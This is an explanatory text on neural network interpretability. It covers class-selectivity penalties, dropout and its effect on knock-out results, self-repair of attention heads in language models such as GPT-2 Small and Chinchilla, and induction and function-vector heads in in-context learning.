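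By 2020, researchers using knock-outs had reached three different conclusions about selective units, depending on whether they looked at average accuracy, single classes or single layers. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that knock-outs could not settle the question because they can't show whether training had to produce selective units.

Knocking out a unit also does not isolate the effect of its selectivity. Selectivity is a property of the unit's responses, and zeroing the unit removes all of them, including whatever they contribute to other classes. Zeroing every selective unit would remove much of the network. To isolate selectivity, researchers need networks in which just as many units work but are less selective.

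Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained such networks by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity).

They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, whose units have to be selective because each represents a class. Training lowers the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. At α = 0, training is normal. They ran 20 seeds for every setting, which matters because they were looking for differences of only a few points.

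They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each. With a selectivity penalty of α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. Stronger penalties gradually erased the gain. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in normal training. Below a selectivity of about 0.10, accuracy got steadily worse.

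The smaller ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, did not improve, but Leavitt and Morcos could cut its selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing its accuracy. Cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. In a third network, modelled on the VGG16 design, a fivefold cut lowered accuracy by 0.5 percent.

Training with these moderate cuts in class selectivity left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, and in ResNet18 raised it. Ordinary training therefore produces more class selectivity than these networks need. The bed unit can still be important in the network that has one, because the later layers of that network learned to use it. A network with good overall accuracy may also do worse on some classes than on others, as the results for bedrooms and waterfalls showed.

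The result also concerns only selectivity for classes. A unit that responds to edges at a particular angle may have a class selectivity near zero, because such edges occur in pictures of every class. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita's finding that removing units with a strong preference for particular orientations hurt accuracy more than removing units without one. A network with little class selectivity may still contain many units specialised for orientation.

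### Did the selectivity move elsewhere?

The penalty applies to single units, so a network could satisfy it by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of them. For example, the response to dogs might spread over 50 units that each also respond to other things, while a weighted sum of the 50 remains as selective as any single unit had been.

Leavitt and Morcos first checked for this by comparing whole layers with canonical correlation analysis, which matches combinations of units in one network to combinations in another. The comparison is unaffected by rotating or rescaling the same information. Networks with identical settings still differ somewhat from seed to seed, so they used the distance between pairs of penalised networks as a baseline. The distance between penalised and normal networks was larger than this baseline at every penalty strength except the weakest one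 in ResNet18. The penalty had therefore done more than redistribute the same responses.

That shows only that the responses were different, not that they were less selective. For the second check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. Their selectivity also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had removed much of the selectivity from mixtures of units as well as from single units.

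The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best directions stayed almost as selective under a strong penalty as under none. Leavitt and Morcos suggest this is because these layers are close to the output, which has to separate the classes. So there is good evidence that networks can work with much less selective units, but weaker evidence that they can work without selective directions just before the output.

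### Does a penalty remove only the property it names?

The penalty could also slow training. ResNet18 normally took about 35 passes through the training data to reach 95 percent of its best accuracy, but took up to 51 with moderate values of α. Leavitt and Morcos describe a follow-up study in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* in which networks with reduced selectivity coped better with corrupted images. The reduced selectivity may have caused this improvement, but the penalty changes training as a whole and may have caused it in some other way.

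The index can also fall without any loss of information about the class. If a unit averages 3 on dogs and 1 on other images, its selectivity is 0.5. If training adds a constant 4 to its activation, the averages become 7 and 5, and selectivity drops to 2/12, or 0.17. The gap between dogs and other images is still 2, and the next layer can subtract the constant. Added constants can't be the only change, because they don't affect either of the two checks, and both showed a change. But they may account for some of the drop in the index.

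Because accuracy held up, harmful side effects are less of a concern. If accuracy had collapsed, it would have been hard to tell whether the missing selectivity or the disrupted training was the cause. A helpful side effect could still mislead, since many additions to the loss reduce overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new data. Reduced overfitting could hide a real drop in accuracy from losing selectivity, or explain the 2 points that ResNet18 gained.

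Leavitt and Morcos also ran the experiment in reverse, which gave some evidence against the idea that any extra term in the loss would help. Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest α they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25 percent. Penalizing some other property that isn't expected to affect accuracy would be a further useful control. The finding that networks need less selectivity than they normally develop is fairly secure, but the claim that selectivity is harmful rests mainly on one network and one dataset.

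### Dropout as a knock-out at every step of training

Dropout makes units less dependent on one another by removing some of them at random throughout training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it as a remedy for overfitting in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They thought co-adaptation was one source of overfitting, because units that work only in a specific combination can fit the training data very well but fail on new images.

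For each training example, dropout temporarily removes a new random selection of hidden units (those between the input and the output), each with a probability of one half. The remaining units process the example, and training adjusts their weights to reduce the error. Every unit therefore gets trained, but alongside a changing set of other units. After training, all the units are present, about twice as many as during training, so the researchers halve their outgoing weights. Current software usually scales up the activations during training instead.

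A network with n hidden units has 2ⁿ possible selections of units to keep. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the method as training all these smaller networks together with shared weights. The full network with reduced weights then approximates an average of their predictions. They also compare co-adaptation to a conspiracy, arguing that ten plots with five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

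Dropout reduced errors on the image datasets of the time. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the best published result for an ordinary network without special tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 with dropout, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the input pixels. On ImageNet, dropout in one layer lowered their error rate from 48.6 to 42.4 percent.

The evidence that dropout worked by breaking up co-adaptation was less direct. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks to compress and reconstruct digits, one with dropout and one without, and displayed what each hidden unit had learned to detect. The units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while most of those trained without it showed no recognisable pattern, although the two networks reconstructed the digits about equally well. This fits the explanation, but whether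 a unit's pattern is recognisable doesn't establish whether the unit depends on others.

### The two-unit network with dropout

In the earlier example, two units both have the value x, with variance 1, and the network should output x. Dropout changes how much the error rises when either unit is knocked out. Without dropout, the two weights sum to 1 after training, and the seed determines how that total is split between them.

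Now suppose that training drops each unit with probability one half. Let v₁ and v₂ be the weights during training. For each example, there are four equally likely cases: both units are present, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The average loss is

¼ [(1 − v₁ − v₂)² + (1 − v₁)² + (1 − v₂)² + 1].

This has a single minimum, at v₁ = v₂ = 2/3. The output is 4/3 of x when both units are present, which is too high by a third, and 2/3 of x when only one is present, which is too low by a third. After training, the weights are halved to (1/3, 1/3).

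Srivastava and colleagues derive the same result for linear networks in general. If a unit stays with probability p, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights after scaling, dropout here amounts to minimising

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + ((1 − p)/p)(w₁² + w₂²).

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a penalty on large weights. At p = 1/2, the factor in front of the penalty is 1, and the minimum is again at (1/3, 1/3). Because the penalty sums the squared weights, it favours two medium weights over one large and one small. It also favours smaller weights overall.

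The finished network outputs 2/3 of x, so its error is x/3 and its loss is 1/9. Knocking out either unit increases the error to 2x/3, which raises the loss by 1/3, to 4/9.

| Weights | Intact loss | Knock out unit 1 | Knock out unit 2 | Train without one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), no dropout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2), no dropout | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3), dropout | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/36 |

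With dropout, every training run ends at the same weights, and knocking out either unit has the same effect, so neither looks idle or indispensable. Without dropout, the effect is 1 for one unit and 0 for the other, and which unit matters depends on the seed.

Knocking out a unit still raises the loss by 1/3, compared with 1/4 at (1/2, 1/2), where the weights are also equal, because the dropout network's weights are smaller. Its output is already a third of x too low before the knock-out, and the loss grows with the square of the shortfall, so a further third adds a lot to the loss. If we instead give the surviving unit its training weight of 2/3 again, the loss is 1/9, the same as with both units.

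Dropout also changes how much the loss rises when the network is retrained without one of its units. A network trained with dropout and only one unit ends up with a weight of 1/2 and a loss of 1/4, so training without the other unit raises the loss from 1/9 to 1/4, an increase of 5/36. A second copy of the same signal, which is useless without dropout, now protects against losing the first and allows the total weight to be larger.

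### Robust up to the dropout rate

Real networks can also withstand dropout by copying information into several units. If training drops 30 percent of the units, the chance of losing three copies at once is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. Srivastava and colleagues considered copying a poor solution and expected units to learn different things instead. Morcos and colleagues suspected that a network forced to memorise would make copies, but only as many as it needed to withstand the dropout rate used in training.

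The test used networks trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, some with correct labels and others with random ones. Both kinds lost little accuracy as long as the share of units knocked out was no larger than the share dropped in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, so the amount of dropout was not the main source of their robustness. The results are consistent with copying but do not show the copies themselves.

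Batch normalization had a broader effect. It computes each unit's mean and standard deviation over the batch of examples that the network processes together in training. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it, then knocked out units in both. The networks with batch normalization were consistently more robust to this. Their units were also less selective, yet carried more mutual information about the class, which suggests that each unit helped to recognise several classes. Batch normalization changes much else about training, so these results do not prove that lower selectivity made the networks robust.

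Zhou and colleagues saw the same spreading of information at the level of single classes. They added dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which lowered accuracy by 2 percent. The most accuracy that any class could lose when one unit was removed from that layer became much smaller, and fewer units matched a concept that people could name. In the layer before, which had no added dropout, single units became more important to particular classes, apparently in compensation. Batch normalization also made single units less important to particular classes, but throughout the network and with little change in overall accuracy.

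The damage from knocking out a unit therefore depends on the training method as well as the task and the architecture. Someone who knocked out units in the ordinary AlexNet would conclude that recognising some places depends heavily on single units. The same experiment on the network with dropout would suggest that the information is spread widely, although both networks learned the same places from the same photographs.

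### Dropout in large language models

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline in dropout rates from 50 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and to no reported dropout in LLaMA. The main reason is that these models usually train on each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit.

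Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps in this setting by training a version of BERT and two sizes of the language model Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout were better at predicting text and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35 percent of training was also worse than not using it at all.

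Liu and colleagues also tried to change individual facts in the BERT models. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, while the other showed no significant difference. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. If so, knocking out a single copy would also do little damage. But this hypothesis rests on results from only one of the two editing methods, and they did not look for the copies.

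Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, confirm that dropout has largely disappeared from pretraining, though it still helps when data is scarce and training repeats the same text. They argue for bringing back layer dropout, a version that skips whole layers at random. In more than 2,400 training runs, with models of up to 8.2 billion parameters, some settings cut training computation by up to 25 percent with about the same or lower loss. The best results came from skipping later layers more often than early ones, and from skipping less as training went on.

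Models trained with layer dropout also tolerate missing layers afterwards, and the average dropout rate in training predicts how well. Borobia and colleagues skipped six layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. This would probably do less damage to a similar model trained with layer dropout, even if the two intact models performed equally well. Most current language models were not trained this way, yet some still compensate when a researcher removes an attention head.

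## Attention heads that compensate when others are removed

Researchers first noticed a language model compensating for missing attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. When they knocked out the three heads that contributed most to the answer in a simple task, other heads made up for most of the loss in the same forward pass. Later studies found similar self-repair in larger models. A head can therefore contribute a lot to the answer in the intact model even if removing it reduces performance only slightly. Researchers disagree about whether idle components take over or the knock-out only removes a signal that other components were already opposing.

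### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) stud
ied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit averaged 3.56 higher than the other name's. A difference of that size corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

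Wang and colleagues traced most of the task to 26 heads. Some detect a repeated name, and others steer attention away from it. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises its logit. Two "negative name mover" heads also attend to the remaining name but lower its logit, perhaps to make the model less confident when it is wrong.

To check for further name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. The negative heads did less to lower the right name's logit, and one helped raise it above the other name's. Several heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues called eight of these "backup name mover" heads. Four of the eight work much like the name movers, two copy both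 names equally, and two attend mostly to the wrong name.

Knocking out heads one at a time in the intact model would probably have missed the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by how much removing each one alone hurt performance. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure rose to 94 percent when heads were ranked by how much more their removal hurt performance once the name movers were gone.

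### Direct and total effects

Each head adds its output to the residual stream. At the end, the model normalizes the stream and measures how far it points in a particular direction for each token, which gives that token's logit. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much of a logit comes straight from one head. If H is the head's output, u is the token's direction and S is the factor by which the final normalization divides the stream, then

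direct effect = (H·u)/S.

The total effect of a head is the change in the logit when a researcher replaces the head's output and lets all later layers recalculate. This measures the effect of a knock-out in logits instead of loss.

If later components did not respond to the knock-out, the logit would fall by exactly the direct effect. If they needed the head's output for their own work, it would fall further. Self-repair makes it fall by less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

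self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but knocking it out lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is the actual change minus the expected change, −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

This number does not distinguish between a later component that starts raising the right token's logit and one that stops lowering it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. When a researcher removes the head, the later component subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is the difference between the head's direct effect of 1 and this drop, or 0.7, even though no other component has taken over the head's job.

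### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of GPT-2 Small's negative name movers, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

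McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's work copy suppression explains by deleting everything else the head does. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text. The head lowers the model's loss on that text, although it lowers the right answer's logit in the name task. A researcher who knocked it out and tested only the name task could conclude that it was harmful.

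Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the negative heads suppress "Mary" in response to the name movers' prediction of it. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared the direct effects of all later heads before and after knocking out the name movers, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair.

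When the name mover heads are removed, the backup heads attend more to the name those heads would have copied, and raise its logit by copying it themselves. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that keeps this attention lower when the name movers are present. When they removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts the name, most backup heads hardly changed, so these heads must respond mainly to something else in that output.

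### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this self-repair, since training a model with parts missing could teach it to cope without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, that was trained without any form of dropout.

The experiment used 1,209 prompts that each require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect.

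In two examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit much more after the knock-out than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers also compensated. They often lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, but they lowered it less after the attention layer that raised it was knocked out.

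These two effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The balance between them changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out the attention in layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. It may still increase self-repair, but McGrath and colleagues did not test this by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout. It is also unclear why a model would learn to withstand the loss of a layer that it never loses in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training steps occasionally break a component, which would make a backup useful during training, but they did not test this.

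### Single heads on ordinary text

Self-repair also occurs outside narrow tests such as the name task and the factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and knocked out one attention head at a time, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in other Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models.

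When Rushing and Nanda knocked out a head, the repair was incomplete on average, so the right token's logit still fell. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it was larger than the original loss, and the model predicted the token better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much its logit would change. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple mechanism.

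They even found it for heads in the last layer. Pythia's attention heads and MLP work side by side within a layer, so only the final normalization comes after the last layer's heads. The normalization factor S is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer,

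change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The other components produce the same outputs as before, but the normalization amplifies them.

How often this happens depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda measured S for one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S fell on 91 percent of these tokens when the replacement was the head's output on other text, 99 percent when it was its average output, and all of them when it was zero.

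In many layers, the final normalization offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda calculated this rough figure from the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

Another part of the repair came from a few neurons in the final MLP layer. Many of these neurons normally counteract the head and do so less after the knock-out, which Rushing and Nanda call "anti-erasure". When they knocked out one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 offset at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Many other neurons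 also changed slightly in both directions, and Rushing and Nanda chose not to give an overall figure for anti-erasure's share of the repair.

The shares also depend on how many heads are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports knocking out retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, which fetch information from earlier in the text. With ten heads removed, self-repair was 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51 of this, and the rest came from weaker copy suppression and the final normalization. With twenty or more heads removed, the other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much as weaker copy suppression.

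Rushing and Nanda suggest that such backups might exist because each layer corrects whatever error the earlier layers have left in the prediction, a view called iterative inference. Several heads could then do the same job, but the earliest would usually do it and leave no error for the others to correct. In support, they note that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text, even when no other head has been removed. But the hypothesis can't cover every head, because those that continue repeated phrases do not seem to have backups.

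### Every knock-out as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They propose that some components oppose a signal whenever it is present, and that knocking out the signal removes that opposition without switching anything on.

An ordinary knock-out cannot test this because it compares the model only with and without the signal, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

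Let a be such a neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, and m the average of the two. If a researcher sets the neuron to a value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

On this scale, as before, 1 leaves the signal intact (v = a), 0 removes it (v = m) and −1 reverses it (v = a′).

This lets us calculate the effect of an ordinary knock-out. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 2. Replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3), or −2, on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which doubles the original signal.

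Replacing the neuron's activation with an average does not solve the problem. If its average over the dataset is 2.5, the dose on the true statement is 0.5. For another pair with activations of 2.2 and 1.8, the same average gives a dose of 2.5, because the dose grows as the difference between the two statements shrinks. If the replacement value comes from another input, the dose depends on which input the researcher draws. The researcher therefore does not choose the dose in any ordinary knock-out.

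Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other components contributed to the verdict at each dose. With the main neurons held at that dose, they gave one later component the value it would have on the partner statement, and recorded how far the right answer's lead over the wrong one fell. They propose that

contribution = own + gain × dose.

Here "own" is the part of a component's output that does not depend on the main neurons, and "gain" is how strongly the component depends on their signal. A component with a negative gain opposes the signal and is called a counterweight, while one with a positive gain passes it on and is called a relay.

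One neuron in Mistral-7B had an own value of −0.39 and a gain of −0.40. Its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, at a dose of 1, and −0.39 at a dose of 0. A researcher who compared only these two states would credit the neuron with 0.40 of repair, although it works against the right verdict in both.

The same law can describe a backup that looks idle in the intact model. If own is 0.5 and the gain is −0.5, the contribution is 0 in the intact model, 0.25 with half the signal removed and 0.5 with all of it removed. By contrast, a component that switched on would stay near 0 until the signal fell below some threshold.

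Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the main neurons could influence. Of these, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½, with a typical error of 9 percent of the direction's full range. They could also use the weights alone to predict roughly which directions would have the largest gains, as one would expect if the gains are built into the network.

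Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 Small by gradually changing the outputs of two name movers to what they would be if the two names were swapped. Ten of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified come late enough in the network to respond. Seven fitted the law, all of them as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had a gain seven times as large as any other head's. Two backup heads hardly responded. The response of the last head, the other negative name mover, was nonlinear, but it became linear when they also controlled head 10.7.

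### Does anything switch on?

Much of the earlier evidence fits this account. The late MLP layers in Chinchilla, the anti-erasure neurons and head 10.7 all oppose the answer in the intact model and oppose it less after a knock-out. This is good reason to think that reduced opposition accounts for a large part of self-repair, though the evidence that it accounts for all self-repair is weaker.

Of the 81 directions, 68 depend on the main neurons, but this count doesn't show how many respond linearly. A slightly curved line predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ better than a straight one. The smooth responses make a sudden switch unlikely for these directions. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they raise or lower the logits of words for truth and falsity, and acknowledge that other components might still activate only after a knock-out.

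The name task may also have been a poor test of whether backup heads switch on. At a dose of −1, the name movers copy the wrong name, and at 0 their output is a mixture of the right and wrong names. They don't stop copying names at any dose between 1 and −1, so a backup head that activates only when no name has been copied might have stayed inactive throughout. McDougall and colleagues' results make this plausible, since the backup heads respond mainly to something other than the prediction of a particular name.

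The two studies conflict less about normalization than their figures suggest. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in a component's contribution, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent of a head's direct effect. The 4.5 percent comes from three example neurons in an experiment that replaced one realistic signal with another, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream. Deleting a signal usually does reduce it, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters in that case.

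Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, while Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text but did not control the dose. They took their replacement values from unrelated text, so uncontrolled doses may have caused some of the variation they saw from token to token. Testing this would require measuring doses on ordinary text, where a sentence has no obvious partner with the opposite answer.

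### Redundancy, self-repair and relearning

Three processes can reduce the effect of removing an attention head, and they are easy to confuse. In redundancy, other components already carry the same information, and their outputs don't change when the head is removed. In self-repair, other components or the normalization offset part of the effect within the same forward pass, while the weights stay fixed. In relearning, further training changes the weights to compensate.

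For example, suppose a model has to choose between two names, and only heads A and B affect the logit difference. In the intact model, the correct name leads by 4 logits and the loss is 0.02. A researcher then removes head A.

| | A and B in the intact model | B after the removal of A | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Self-repair | 4 and 0 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Relearning | 4 and 0 | 0, then 4 after more training | 0.67, then 0 |

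When two heads carry redundant information, the increase in loss from removing one understates how much the network needs that information. Removing either head, A or B, raises the loss by 0.11, but removing both raises it by 0.67. B contributes 2 to the logit difference whether or not A is removed, so removing A lowers the difference by A's full direct effect, which means no self-repair is involved.

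Because of self-repair, the rise in loss from knocking out a head usually understates what the head does in the intact model. In the table, A provides the entire lead of 4 logits, yet removing it raises the loss by only 0.03. The rise in loss can instead overstate the head's role if later components depend on the head and do worse without it. Self-repair can also hide the benefit of removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit. If a researcher knocks out head 10.7, for instance, the other negative name mover suppresses copied words more strongly.

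The weights stay fixed during a knock-out, so relearning cannot change the measured effect. The measurement therefore overestimates what the network would lose after recovery training. In the table, the effect of removing A falls from 0.67 to 0 once B has learned A's function.

Self-repair in a trained network also provides little evidence about how much performance would drop if the network were trained without the head. Components that oppose a head learned to do so while the head was there, and a network trained without it would have no such signal to oppose. That network might or might not find another way to do the task, and knocking the head out of the original network would cause the same small drop in performance either way.

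## Induction heads and syntactic attention suppressed during training

Induction heads and syntactic attention both form suddenly while a language model is being trained, just as the loss drops sharply. Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and syntactic attention connects grammatically related words. Experiments on finished models suggested that both were important, so researchers trained new models while suppressing one or the other. Models with much weaker induction still learned to pick up new tasks from examples, but models without syntactic attention were worse at grammar.

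### How an induction head copies

Suppose a text contains the words "vintage cars", and the word "vintage" appears again later. In this example from Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, an induction head makes "cars" the more likely next word. The process takes two heads in different layers:

- A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. The vector for "cars" then also contains the information that "vintage" came before.
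- In a later layer, the induction head attends from the second "vintage" to the token that carries this information, which is "cars", and raises its logit.

After any sequence of the form A, B, …, A, an induction head predicts B, even if A and B are random tokens that never occur together in normal text. To find induction heads, researchers give a model an input in which a random sequence of tokens appears twice in a row. A head's matching score is the average share of its attention that goes from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

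Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a simplified two-layer transformer to look up labels in a list. They proved that, under idealised assumptions, 19 numbers are enough to describe all its weights throughout training. Only three of these grew large, and together they formed an induction head. When the researchers trained the model with only those three, the head formed slightly sooner. An induction head can therefore form without help from the rest of the network, but the experiment does not show whether the network's other abilities depend on the head.

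### The case for induction heads

In-context learning is the ability to do a new task from information in the prompt, without a change to the weights. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should continue with "Cairo". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce much of this ability. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In small models, this gap widened suddenly as induction heads formed, and knocking those heads out narrowed it.

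The gap is a difference between two losses, so it can also grow when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that knocking out most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. Suppose the loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.5 on the 500th, a gap of 0.5. A knock-out that damages ordinary prediction might raise the losses to 3.4 and 2.7. The loss rises less at the 500th token because the longer context makes up for some of the damage. The gap would then be 0.7, even though the model predicts both tokens worse.

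Crosbie and Shutova tested in-context learning more directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the prompt labelled four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B labelled 91.3 percent of new sequences correctly. The researchers then knocked out the 1 percent of heads with the highest matching scores, about ten heads, by replacing each head's output with its average. Accuracy fell to 59.7 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Knocking out the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers lowered it only to 85.9 percent.

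A head may do several things, so removing it doesn't by itself show that the lost copying caused the damage. Crosbie and Shutova therefore left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy fell to 65.3 percent, so losing this pattern of attention accounted for most of the damage.

Induction heads also helped when the examples did not match the question exactly. In another task, the model had to recognise pairs such as a fruit followed by an animal, and no example repeated a word from the question. Knocking out 3 percent of the model's heads lowered accuracy from 99.4 to 69.4 percent when they were induction heads, and to 98.3 percent when they were chosen at random. But the answers to these tasks, "Foo" and "Bar", were in the prompt, so the model had to copy a label to answer. The results are therefore weaker evidence about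 tasks like the one with "Cairo", where the answer does not appear in the prompt.

### Function-vector heads

Other attention heads carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. Researchers find these function-vector heads by averaging a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average. The head's score is

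P(right answer with the average inserted) − P(right answer without it).

A high score means that the head's output can tell the rest of the network which task to do even when the examples don't.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They defined each group as the top 2 percent of heads by the corresponding score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others only 5 to 15 percent of induction heads were also function-vector heads. The two scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and induction heads likewise had high function-vector scores.

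This overlap affected the knock-out results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. In earlier knock-outs, researchers may therefore have attributed to induction heads in general an effect that came from removing heads that did both jobs.

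The results also depend on model size and the measure used. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did. This gap, which Olsson and colleagues used, therefore measures something different from the ability to learn a task from examples.

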